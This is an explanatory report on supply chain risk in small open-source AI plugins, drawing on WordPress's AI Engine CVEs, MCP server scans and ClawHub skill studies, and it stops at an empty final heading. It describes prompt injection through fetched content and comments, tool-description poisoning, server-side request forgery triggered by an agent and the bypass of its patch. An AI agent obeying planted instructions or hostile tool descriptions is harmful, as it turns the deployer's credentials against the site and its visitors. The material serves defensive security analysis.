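# Supply chain risk in small open-source AI plugins

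## What AI integration plugins are and who makes, lists and runs them

A plugin is an add-on that extends an existing program and runs with some or all of that program's permissions. AI integration plugins connect language models to other software and data, such as websites, files, databases, mail and code repositories. Single developers and very small teams write most of them and publish the source code for anyone to use. Users usually install code from someone they have never met, and often receive every later change that person makes. Supply chain risk is the danger that a flaw or hostile change anywhere between the author and the user will cause a problem in every system that runs the plugin. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of defences for AI tools, places this risk at a stage before the software runs. Once a compromised component has entered the channel people use to find and update software,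 the programs that depend on it can run it correctly and still do harm.

### From the author to the deployer

AI Engine is an AI integration plugin for the website software WordPress. It adds chatbots to a site and generates text and images for it, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Jordy Meow, a software engineer in Tokyo who works under the name Meow Apps, began writing the plugin in December 2022. WordPress is the host, the program the plugin is added to, and Meow is the maintainer, the person or group that controls the code and its releases.

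Meow publishes through the WordPress.org plugin directory, which is a registry, a public catalogue from which people find and install plugins. A team at WordPress.org reviews each new plugin before listing it. Developers upload code to the directory through Subversion, a system that stores successive versions of files. The developer guide *Using Subversion* tells them to keep work in progress in a folder called trunk and to give each release its own numbered folder, such as /tags/1.1 for version 1.1. Meow's WordPress.org profile, *Jordy Meow*, lists an example from 2024, in which one commit fixed how the plugin's engines load and the next created the tag for version 2.2.94.

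The deployer is the person or organisation that installs the plugin and runs it in its own system, here the owner of a WordPress site. To set up *AI Engine*, according to its directory listing, the deployer copies the plugin's folder into the site's plugins directory, activates it from a menu, obtains an API key (a secret code that identifies a customer) from a model provider, and enters the key in the settings. The provider bills the deployer directly. The plugin's code runs inside WordPress on the deployer's server and has the same access as WordPress, including to the site's database and files, and to the key. The listing disclaims liability for any losses and makes the deployer responsible for the safety of the stored data.

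Updates come through the same channel as the plugin itself. The deployer can install each new version by hand or turn on automatic updates for that plugin, in which case WordPress checks for new versions twice a day by default and installs them. Meow Apps' product page, *AI Engine*, lists more than 500 versions since 2022, about one every three days. A site that updates this plugin automatically therefore receives new code from one developer several times a month, most likely without anyone at the site reading it before it runs.

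### Wrapper plugins and agent plugins

AI Engine is a wrapper plugin, which connects an existing application to an AI provider's model. The application calls the model when a visitor opens the chatbot or an editor asks for a draft. With an agent plugin, the model makes the calls instead. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software, and the plugin gives it tools or instructions to use when it decides a task needs them. The two main kinds of agent plugin are MCP servers and skills.

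The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard that lets agents discover and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through this protocol. For example, the tools in the reference server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, include ones that read an issue, fetch a file's contents and open a pull request (a proposed code change), according to *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of MCP projects. With these tools, a coding assistant can read a bug report, look at the relevant files and submit a repair. The deployer lists the server and the command that starts it in a configuration file. The host, here a program such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, reads the file when it runs and connects to every server listed.

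A server that starts this way runs on the deployer's machine. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of the official MCP registry, points out that such a program can use the deployer's credentials, open their files and reach anything on the network that their machine can reach. The GitHub server also holds whatever access token the deployer has given it. If the launch command names an exact version, a practice known as pinning, the server's own code stays the same until the deployer changes the entry. If the command names only the package, a later launch may bring in a newer release without anyone deciding to update.

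A skill is a folder that holds a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, often with scripts beside it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-review skill. Its text file has a short description, trigger phrases such as "security audit", a request for permission to read files and run shell commands, and three steps, the second of which is to run a bundled script on every source file. The agent at first loads only the description, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and runs the script when the instructions call for it.

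ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. One of its listings, *Claude Skill*, gives two ways to install a skill, either typing a one-line command or copying the folder into the agent's skills directory. The host then runs the skill's commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges and feeds the output back to the model, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Browser extensions run their code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited access, but Liu and colleagues write that MCP servers and skills have no such restriction. They add that a user approves a skill as a whole, usually without reading it, and the skill can then read files, write files and open network connections without further approval.

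ClawHub keeps numbered versions of skills, but *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software-engineering skills it sampled there stopped changing after their first release. On GitHub, people share skills by copying folders, and 50.5% of the files in the *GitSkills* (2026) dataset are exact copies of another file in it. A correction to the original reaches a copy only if someone applies it there too.

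A single package can belong to both kinds. AI Engine, for example, has included its own MCP server since April 2025. Agents such as Claude and ChatGPT can use it to edit a site's posts and, with the paid version, manage the site's other plugins and its database. A chatbot on the public pages and an agent that can edit the site then depend on the same code.

### What the long tail is

Discussions of plugin security often focus on the long tail, the many small plugins rather than the few large ones. "Small" can mean that a plugin has few users, few people working on it, or few outsiders looking at it. AI Engine, a WordPress plugin made by Meow Apps, is small only in the second sense. Its readme file listed a single contributor in February 2026, Meow's own account. But Meow Apps reported more than 90,000 active installations in December 2026, far more than most plugins in the WordPress directory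 have. The plugin also has 889 user reviews and a formal channel for reporting security flaws, run by the security company Patchstack.

A plugin can be defined as part of the long tail if it has few users or few maintainers, and any claim about the tail has to make clear which. Outside scrutiny is better treated as a separate property, since a heavily scrutinised plugin can still depend on one person. The number of users limits the harm that one flaw can do, which is why *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skill listings, left out unused skills: "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody". The number of maintainers limits how much they can repair and how well the plugin survives a maintainer's illness, loss of interest or stolen password. AI Engine's release pace shows that one person can work quickly, but some 90,000 sites depend on that person continuing to do so.

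Measurements of agent plugins show how far the senses of "small" diverge. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads in June 2026, and that the top tenth took 46.93% of all downloads. Download counts are weak evidence of whether anyone still uses a skill. Scrutiny was thinner, with neither a star nor a comment on 77.86% of listings. Among MCP projects, *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) verified 2,297 repositories and found a median of four contributors, with teams of two to five active people behind most servers and clients. These projects were comparatively well known, with a median of 156 stars, compared with one star in Kraishan's census of the whole official registry.

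Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, tried to separate serious MCP repositories from toys by keeping any with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Of the 33,319 that qualified, 3,703 met all three criteria, so about eight in nine fell short on at least one.

### How many there are

Totals depend heavily on what counts as a plugin. The WordPress figure is the least ambiguous, because one directory holds the plugins and its staff count them. davidperez reported the total for the end of August 2025 in *Stats of Plugins Team after WordCamp US*. That total covers all kinds of plugins and does not separate out those that connect to AI. Submissions averaged 235 a week in the first eight months of 2025, and *Update on the status of the team* (2026) put them at around 700 a week in May 2026. The directory has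 very probably grown since August 2025, although reviewers turn many submissions away.

Li and colleagues collected every skill entry in ClawHub's public Git mirror in March 2026. The entries came from 17,130 authors, who averaged fewer than three skills each. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the active listings for the same month from creation dates and archived records, and counted far fewer. The two methods evidently differ in what they treat as a live skill, so any growth rate depends on which count it starts from. Later snapshots by Xiong and Zhang and by *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) give similar totals. SkillsMP, a different registry, indexes every public skill file it finds on GitHub, and *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports a total from it about 25 times ClawHub's.

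MCP servers present the same difficulty. Kraishan counted entries in the official registry. Tounoussi and colleagues combined five directories, six package registries and code search, and call the results candidates because they have not checked how many are servers. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub for 24 variants of MCP's name, which also finds programs that use MCP but aren't servers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of MCP servers, examined 1,899.

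| Population | Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress.org plugins of all kinds | 31 August 2025 | 60,187 | davidperez |
| ClawHub skills, public Git mirror | March 2026 | 48,682 | Li and colleagues |
| ClawHub active listings, reconstructed | March 2026 | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub public skills | 31 May 2026 | 67,478 | *ClawHub Security Signals* |
| ClawHub active listings | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
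| ClawHub active listings | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| Skills in the SkillsMP index | 6 June 2026 | 1,640,440 | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
| Servers in the official MCP registry | August 2026 | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| Candidate MCP server projects | June 2026 | 78,302 | Tounoussi and colleagues |
| GitHub repositories matching MCP search terms | 14 June 2026 | 148,919 | Chidambaram and colleagues |

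### Flaws, attacks and two hard cases

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. Malicious code, or malware, is code that somebody planted on purpose. Li and colleagues distinguish the two, but Liu and colleagues call both "vulnerabilities" because their scanner cannot reliably tell carelessness from intent, so the percentages in the two studies do not measure the same thing. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, which lets everyone who runs the affected software check for the same problem. Prompt injection is text planted in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow it as an instruction.

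These terms developed around programs that a user installs and runs, and they fit some agent plugins badly, such as skills that contain no code. Li and colleagues found executable code in 44.3% of ClawHub's skills; the other 27,102 were text only. (*ClawHub Security Signals* reports code files in only 10.06% of its entries, but it counts only the files included in its public dataset.) A text file does not run, so it cannot literally run with anyone's permissions, but the agent that reads it acts with the permissions the host allows. For example, the text of the *Claude Skill* listing tells the agent to act as a recommendation engine for 5,494 other skills and to supply installation instructions, so a few paragraphs of text can influence which outside code ends up on a user's machine.

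It makes sense, then, to count a text-only skill as a plugin, though what it can do depends on the host. Xiong and Zhang note that the same skill text can have different powers in different deployments. Common security scans also miss much of the risk in these skills. In the study by Li and colleagues, the dependency scan covered only skills that declare the outside packages they use, and the code scan covered only those with Python or JavaScript, so a clean result from either doesn't show that a text-only skill is safe.

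An MCP server that a stranger hosts remotely is the other awkward case, but it counts as a plugin for purposes of supply chain risk because it extends the host and can act through it. The deployer installs no code and only adds a web address to the configuration file. Kraishan found remote addresses in 35.9% of the registry's version records and installable packages in 73.1%, so some servers offer both. The remote program runs on the stranger's machine with the stranger's permissions and cannot open the deployer's files by itself. However, it receives whatever the agent sends, which may include credentials. Its tool descriptions and replies also go into the model's context, where they can affect what the agent does next with the deployer's permissions.

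A deployer has less control over updates to a remote server, because there is no local copy to pin and the operator can change the program between one request and the next. Even if the operator publishes the source code, the deployer cannot easily confirm that the server runs it. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.16% of those with more than one published version, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan judges that most of these were surely routine migrations, but the protocol does not notify clients already connected of such a move, and neither they nor the registry can tell a migration from a takeover.

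## What an attacker gains from a flawed AI plugin

An attacker's gain from a flaw depends mostly on what the plugin can reach and who can influence its behavior. The properties that matter most in AI plugins are the credentials they hold, the input a model assembles from untrusted content, and the plugin text a model reads as instructions. Ordinary plugins also hold credentials and process untrusted input, though usually with no model in between. Very few contain text that can change what their host does.

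### Credentials the plugin holds

A credential is a secret, such as a password, an API key or an access token, that a program presents to prove that it is allowed to do something. AI plugins are not unusual in holding credentials worth stealing. A shop's payment plugin holds a key to the owner's account with a payment company, and a backup plugin may hold one for cloud storage. Anyone who has a wrapper plugin's key can spend the deployer's money with a model provider. An agent plugin's token can be far more useful to an attacker, because it gives access to everything the agent is allowed to do.

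AI Engine has both kinds of secret. Its MCP server lets an agent edit posts, manage media files and change user accounts. To use these functions, a deployer has to turn on the Dev Tools setting and then the MCP module, which is off by default.

On 21 May 2025 the WordPress security company Wordfence found that any logged-in user of a site with the module on could call these functions. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) reports that the plugin checked only that a user was logged in and ignored their role. The lowest standard role in WordPress is subscriber, which anyone can get on many sites by registering. A subscriber could call the function that edits accounts and make themselves an administrator. An administrator can upload a plugin with a back door in it, rewrite any page or redirect the site's visitors.

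Deployers could also set a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it, but this did not keep subscribers out. The plugin checked tokens only when a request contained one. Otherwise it used the login test, which every subscriber passed. Version 2.8.4 closed both gaps by requiring the administrator role by default and refusing requests without the token if one was configured.

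An attacker needed no account to exploit the second flaw, CVE-2025-11749. AI Engine's MCP settings had an option called No-Auth URL, also off by default, which put the bearer token inside the web address that an agent connects to. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses at which programs can send requests to a site, and a plugin has to mark any address that should be left out. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) describes how AI Engine did not mark these addresses, so the token appeared in the public index. The code that Wordfence had printed in June treats a request bearing the right token as coming from the site's administrator, so anyone who read the token in the index could send requests as the administrator.

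| | CVE-2025-5071 | CVE-2025-11749 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that had to be on | Dev Tools, then the MCP module | No-Auth URL, in the MCP settings |
| Who could attack | Anyone with an account on the site | Anyone |
| Affected versions | 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 | Up to 3.1.3 |
| Found or reported | 21 May 2025 | 4 October 2025 |
| Developer told | 21 May 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Fixed | 18 June 2025 (2.8.4) | 19 October 2025 (3.1.4) |
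| Published | 18 June 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

The 100,000 sites in Wordfence's headlines are those that had the plugin installed. Neither flaw gave an attacker control of a site that kept the default settings, and Wordfence published no estimate of how many had changed them. The exposed sites could be a small fraction of the total, but they would include those whose deployers had given an agent the most power.

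Meow answered the May report within an hour and took four weeks to release the fix. Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2025), the entry for that flaw in its vulnerability database, has the same date as the fix, so deployers had no time to update before the flaw became public. In October, Wordfence took ten days to confirm a report that Emiliano Versini had sent through its bounty programme, and Meow then released a fix within five days. This time deployers had 16 days to update before the flaw became public. Wordfence says Versini found the flaw only one day after it entered the plugin, which seems inconsistent with the listing of every version up to 3.1.3 as affected.

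Version 3.1.4 takes the token out of the index, but anyone who had already copied it could keep using it until the deployer set a new one. A site that updated automatically and did nothing else may therefore have remained vulnerable. Wordfence's *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025), the database entry for this flaw, showed two blocked attacks in 24 hours in the autumn of 2026, nearly a year after publication. This small count covers only sites that run Wordfence's firewall.

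The same weakness returned in May 2026 through a different sign-in method. AI Engine supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access without giving it a password. In version 3.4.9, any valid OAuth token gave access to the MCP functions, even if its holder was not an administrator, according to Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026). A subscriber could therefore become an administrator again. The repaired code that Wordfence had published a year earlier already accepted any valid OAuth token, but Wordfence lists only version 3.4.9 as affected, so something else may have kept subscribers from obtaining a token before then.

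In AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS, another, smaller wrapper plugin for WordPress, the exposed credential was only a provider's key. CleanTalk's *AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS, CVE-2026-1336* (2026) reports that two of the plugin's functions, one that saved data and one that fetched the ChatGPT key, ran without checking the caller's permissions. A visitor with no account could view, change or delete the key. Version 2.7.5 fixed part of the problem and 2.7.6 fixed the rest.

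A copied key works from anywhere until the deployer cancels it with the provider. An attacker who replaces the key might run the site's chatbot through their own account, while deleting the key only stops the chatbot. None of these actions gives the attacker control of the website. An earlier flaw in the same plugin also let any visitor retrieve the key, according to Wordfence's *AI ChatBot with ChatGPT and Content Generator by AYS <= 2.0.9*.

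Severity scores treat stolen keys inconsistently. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1336* (2026) gives the flaw 5.3 out of 10, a score that assumes no loss of confidentiality, but also reports that attackers can view the key. Before version 3.6.4, AI Engine had a comparable flaw that let users with the Editor role read the site's stored API key and tokens. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, scores that flaw 6.5 in *CVE-2026-16954* (2026), while Wordfence scores it 2.7. A deployer who ranks updates by score alone could easily leave the fix for a leaked key until last.

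### Input that a model assembles

Plugins have always had to deal with hostile input. The developer of a web form can see where the input arrives and knows that a stranger typed it. An agent plugin gets its input from a model, which may have composed it after reading a web page, email or bug report written by a stranger, but the request looks like an ordinary call from the deployer's own agent.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 43 were taint-style flaws, which let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation such as a shell command, a file path, a network request or a database query. The most common was command injection, in which text meant as data runs as a command, with 27 cases. Forty of the 53 flaws took effect when a model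 called a tool and filled in its parameters. The sample includes only reported flaws, many of them in well-known projects, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistake that occur than of how often they occur.

CVE-2025-5276 is one of the 53. It affected Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages, PDFs and other files into Markdown, a plain text format. One of its tools fetches the page at a given web address and returns the text. The original code checked only that the address was not empty. But the server runs inside the deployer's network, so it can open pages that an outsider cannot, such as a device's control panel or a service that answers only local requests.

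An attacker could therefore write a prompt that led the agent to request an internal address, and the tool would fetch it. This is called server-side request forgery. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, two other Markdownify tools have the same problem, one for Bing searches and one for YouTube pages, and the attacker's prompt only has to reach the host. Snyk, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, had it published on 29 May 2025.

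The maintainer's patch, which let the tool fetch only ordinary web addresses and refused private ones, was incomplete. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) describes two ways around it. An attacker could evade the check for private addresses with a suitable host name. The server also followed redirects without checking where they led, so a public page could redirect it to an internal one. The bypass received the identifier CVE-2025-65512 in December 2025. OSV's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025), published the same month, records a similar bypass of the private-address check in another MCP server, fetch-mcp.

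Advisories conflict on whether Markdownify is still vulnerable. GCVE lists the bypass as affecting version 0.0.2 and earlier, but Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.1.0* also lists it for version 1.1.0, with no fixed version available. Either version 1.1.0 is still vulnerable or Snyk's entry is out of date, and a deployer would have to read the code to know which.

### Plugin text that a model reads as instructions

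When an agent uses an MCP server, the model sees only each tool's name, description and input format, not its code. Shi and colleagues point out that the protocol has no security check of its own at this stage, so the model has to judge whether a call is safe, largely from those descriptions. Markdownify described its web tool as "Convert a webpage to markdown", which gives a model no reason to refuse an internal address. Of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues gathered from 100 popular MCP projects, 7% included guidance on security.

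People read a WordPress plugin's description to decide whether to install the plugin, but WordPress itself doesn't act on the description. An agent plugin's description continues to influence the agent's behaviour after installation, and a text-only skill works entirely through its text.

Shi and colleagues measured the strength of this influence by rewriting the descriptions but not the servers' code. They wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the flaws they had collected and gave them to GPT-4o. With the original descriptions, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. A general warning about the type of flaw cut this to 21.6%, and a description of the specific risk in each tool cut it to 6.7%. Even a warning about the wrong flaw cut it to 9.9%, so much of the effect seems to come from making the model more cautious rather than from telling it about the actual flaw. With the original descriptions, having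 the model reconsider each call reduced the rate to 2.2%.

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave. But the experiment shows that a few sentences in a plugin can determine whether a model makes a dangerous call. An author can use those sentences to warn the model, or, if hostile, to plant instructions. A warning also leaves the flaws in the code, so an attacker can still exploit them if a prompt gets around the warning or a model ignores it.

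### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norman Hardy described a similar failure in his article *The Confused Deputy*. A computing company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging notes, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in that system folder. The customer didn't have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file with its notes.

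A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler got its permission from the company and the file name from the customer, and it could not tell whose authority it was using when it wrote to the file. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer supply the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the customer could.

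Web developers know the problem from cross-site request forgery, in which a page or link makes a logged-in person's browser send a request the person never intended. The browser is the deputy, and it acts with the authority of the person's login. AI Engine had such a flaw in 2026, in the code that handles sign-in for MCP. According to INCIBE, an attacker with no account could create a new administrator account on a site by getting its administrator to click a link.

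Developers can reliably block forged requests by putting an unpredictable code in the site's own forms and rejecting any request that arrives without it. Agents have no equally reliable defence. A model receives the user's request and the content it has fetched as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in an email for something the user wants. Agents also tend to have broad permissions, because deployers want one agent to do many jobs, and they read a great deal of material written by strangers. Each of these conditions existed before, but an agent that browses, reads mail and edits files combines them all.

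Suppose a site owner has connected an agent to AI Engine's MCP server and asks it to summarise the latest comments. One comment contains an instruction to change a particular subscriber's role to administrator. If the agent follows it, the request carries a valid token, and WordPress processes it as a role change made by an administrator. The 2025 and 2026 fixes would not prevent this, because they check whether the caller is authorised to act, and the agent is.

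Meow Apps has added a safeguard for one such route. In July 2026 the paid version of AI Engine gained the Workspace, a chat screen inside WordPress that can act on the site through MCP tools. According to AI Engine's *Changelog*, a person has to approve each tool that would change the site before the tool runs. The safeguard depends on that person reading the request, and the changelog describes it only for the Workspace, not for outside agents that connect through MCP.

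In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and concluded that every attack they describe on an agent's use of tools has a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the party a program acts for, so the phrase roughly means that the agent gives an outsider's words the trust due to the user. One person classified all the papers, which is limited support for a claim about every attack, but the finding fits the cases above.

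### How much of this is new

Chu also argues that some threats to agents have no direct analogue in traditional software security, such as a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions. However, most of the flaws that maintainers have had to fix would be familiar to any web developer.

| Flaw | Kind of mistake | Part played by a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Engine, CVE-2025-5071 | Missing permission check | None |
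| AI Engine, CVE-2025-11749 | Secret shown in public | None |
| AI Engine, CVE-2026-8719 | Missing permission check | None |
| AI Engine, CVE-2026-15988 | Cross-site request forgery | None |
| AYS chatbot, CVE-2026-1336 | Missing permission check | None |
| Markdownify, CVE-2025-5276 | Server-side request forgery | Passes on the attacker's address |
| Drupal AI module, CVE-2025-13981 | Unfiltered output | Writes the harmful output |
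| Drupal AI SEO/GEO Analyzer, CVE-2026-15085 | Unfiltered output | Writes the harmful output |
| AI Engine, CVE-2026-96561 | Unfiltered output | Reads planted text |

In the first five rows, an attacker sends ordinary web requests and never needs to interact with a model. AI changes what the attacker can gain. A missing permission check in a contact form might expose some messages, while the same mistake in AI Engine's MCP module let an attacker take over the site, because the module is designed to give a program an administrator's powers.

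Markdownify falls in between. A website that converts pages for its visitors could have the same flaw and the same fix. With Markdownify, however, the attacker doesn't need access to the deployer's system and can instead leave the prompt where the agent will read it.

The last three flaws could not exist in the same form without a model. Drupal (2026), which makes another open-source website program, described one in an add-on that analyses how well a page will do in search engines. The add-on sends the page and its comments to a model, turns the reply into a web page and saves this report for privileged users. Anyone who can post a comment can use it to get the model to include harmful code in its reply, and the code then runs in the browser of whoever opens the report. Drupal (2025) had fixed a similar flaw in its main AI module seven months earlier. The AI Engine flaw, judging by its title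 in Wordfence's database, starts with text that an outsider gets into the server's error log and continues through an AI feature called Advisor.

Even these attacks depend on an old mistake, displaying text without removing code from it. The developers treated the model's reply as their own program's output, although a stranger's comment had partly shaped it. Filtering the reply fixes that mistake, but the model can still follow instructions in the comment. Drupal counts it as a mitigating factor that prompt injection does not work every time. This reduces the risk somewhat, but an attacker who can post one comment can usually post several.

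Wordfence's lists for AI Engine give a rough idea of how common each type of flaw is. The company published 18 flaws in the plugin between 30 July and 30 October 2026. Seven have "missing authorization" in their titles, and most of the other titles name equally traditional errors, such as letting users read files they should not. One of the seven let visitors run queries on the site's AI model without permission. Only one of the 18 titles mentions prompt injection.

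Such counts probably understate the newer problem. When an agent follows instructions in a hostile comment while using a correctly written plugin, there is no faulty version to list, so the incident may never become a CVE.

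## How many plugins have flaws that can be exploited

CVE counts include only flaws someone has found and reported. To estimate how many more there are, researchers scan plugins' source code in bulk. The share of plugins in which they find flaws ranges from about 0.3% to about half. The large scans from 2025 and 2026 cover MCP servers and skills, so they provide little evidence about wrapper plugins such as AI Engine.

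These figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things. A scanner alert is a program's report that some code looks dangerous. A confirmed flaw is one that a person has examined and judged to be real. A reachable flaw is one that attacker-controlled input can get to during normal use of the plugin. There are usually far fewer confirmed flaws than alerts, and fewer reachable flaws than confirmed ones.

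A plugin can contain a real flaw that is hard to exploit. In a travel-booking skill on ClawHub, one script inserts unchecked city names, dates and passenger details into a shell command, a line of text that the operating system runs. An attacker who controlled the city name could add their own command. But Li and colleagues point out that the skill's instructions tell the agent to run other scripts, which bypass the faulty one. An agent that follows the instructions never runs the code that a scanner would flag.

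### Scanner alerts

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 MCP servers but scanned only the 583 that had at least ten stars on GitHub. SonarQube, a general code checker, reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them, or 7.2%. The most common problem was a password or key left in the code, which affected 3.6% of the servers. The researchers checked by hand that a sample of the alerts was categorized correctly, but they did not check whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

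Some of these alerts have little to do with MCP. Only five projects had more than five alerts, and all five were existing applications that had added an MCP server. In those projects, 85% of the alerts concerned deployment files.

The study's other headline figure is that 5.5% of servers showed signs of tool poisoning, meaning instructions hidden in a tool's description to mislead the model. The scanner had to run each server, which took a lot of setup, so the researchers drew a sample of 83 and managed to scan 73. Four of those showed signs of poisoning, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The scanner also checked only the descriptions. It did not flag a server for Apple's Notes app that needed access to the user's whole disk, a requirement the researchers noticed while installing it.

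The 583 servers did well on the usual measures of a software project's health. The median server received 5.5 commits a week, compared with 2.5 for open-source projects in general, and 90% of automated builds succeeded, compared with 70%. But these were popular projects in their first burst of activity. MCP was only about six months old, and the median server had two contributors. A high commit rate also doesn't show that a server is secure, because commits can add flaws as well as remove them.

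Li and colleagues found a much higher rate of alerts when they checked skills' declared dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on, against a public database of known vulnerabilities. The scanner could work out exact dependency versions for 3,128 of the 48,682 skills in ClawHub, and 1,555 of those included a version with a known vulnerability (CVE). That is about half of the skills the scanner could check but only 3.2% of the registry, because most skills declare no dependencies.

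For 78.3% of these 1,555 skills, at least one CVE was already public when the author published the skill. Those CVEs had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version of the package was available in 98.6% of cases. In npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, by contrast, 93% of vulnerable versions entered projects before anyone had disclosed the flaw.

The 78.3% figure needs some caution, because the scanner chose a version whenever an author named a package without one. The share falls to 57.1% for versions that authors pinned themselves. In Python skills, 85.8% of the vulnerable pinned versions come from five authors who published lists of every package on their own computers. One author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

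Six months after the first scan, Li and colleagues fetched the current files of the 1,279 affected skills that ClawHub still listed. They could recheck 16,153 pairings of a skill with a known vulnerability, and 88.7% were still present. Developers had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7%. But 55% of the skills had a new version since the first scan, so developers were still working on many of them without fixing the dependencies.

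### Confirmed flaws

Kraishan ran a scanner with 31 patterns on the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry. It raised at least one alert for 15.2% of the servers and a high-severity alert for 11.14%. Kraishan then checked 294 of the alerts by hand to measure how reliable they were, and 56% were real.

The accuracy of the alerts varied greatly with the type of flaw. Of 42 alerts about unpinned dependencies, 39 were correct. Alerts about command injection, one of the most dangerous types of flaw, were the least reliable, with only seven of 42 correct. A scanner can easily detect a missing version number, but it is harder to determine automatically whether a piece of text ever reaches a shell. Correcting each type for its own error rate lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity flaw to about 7.6%. Kraishan did all the checking alone and counted undecidable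 cases as false alarms, which makes this a cautious estimate.

Li and colleagues reviewed every alert of the main types instead of a sample. To find flaws in skills' own code, they looked for places where text from the agent could reach an operation that runs commands or code. The scanner flagged 848 skills, and the reviewers confirmed flaws in 315 (37.1%). Of the rest, 388 were scanner errors, and in another 111 the input came from a source that someone attacking the agent could not control. None of the 315 looked malicious on inspection.

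The 315 plugins are about 0.6% of the registry. This is a minimum, because the scan skipped two JavaScript file types, and the researchers confirmed 32 more when they added them. A second reviewer independently labelled all 848 cases and agreed only moderately well with the first, mainly because it was often unclear whether the agent or the person running it sets a value.

Risky installation instructions are more common than flaws in the code. Li and colleagues estimate from hand-labelled samples that about 910 skills have a risky instruction in their text files, such as a command that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. Only about 40 skills have such a command in their installation scripts, where a conventional scan would look. A command in the text runs only if the agent or user decides to run it. The scanner also flagged 433 skills that seemed to print a password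 or key where the model would read it, but only 22 did.

#### TrendAI's estimate for 19,000 repositories

In *Hunt Them All*, the security company TrendAI used AI models to scan 19,077 public MCP repositories. An agent running on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass with stricter instructions kept just over 15,000. TrendAI drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed those 438 and confirmed that 93 were exploitable.

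More than half of the 438 were alerts that made no sense in context. In some, the agent reported a way to make unauthorised changes to a database when the server already let its users make such changes.

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the sampled findings. TrendAI multiplies this share by 19,000 repositories to get about 770, with a range of 600 to 1,650. Its summary gives that range as the number of repositories with exploitable flaws. But the 4.1% is a share of findings, and one repository can have several findings or none. Multiplying 4.1% by the roughly 15,000 findings the sample came from gives about 610 flaws.

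The 93 flaws came from 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The real number of repositories is probably lower, since a sample of findings catches only some of the flaws that share a repository. But the Claude agent also discarded 1,849 findings that no person checked. TrendAI allows that the agent may have missed up to 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the 610 to about 1,000.

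TrendAI also reports signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with at least 20% of all repositories, and concludes that such code is over-represented among the vulnerable ones. The comparison is weak because the 20% is a deliberately cautious estimate and the result depends on which signs are counted. Among all repositories, 23.6% contained decorative boxes made of text characters and 50.3% had unused imports. TrendAI does not explain which signs it counted for the 42.6%. If any one sign was enough, the figure for all repositories would be at least 50.3%, which is higher than the figure for the vulnerable ones.

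GitHub's contributor records also point the other way, listing AI tools in 8.3% of all repositories but only 3% of the vulnerable ones (two of 68). Larger projects can contain more emoji and more mistakes, and TrendAI did not adjust for size. These figures can't show that AI-written servers are less secure, though they may well be.

#### Flaws that combine two tools

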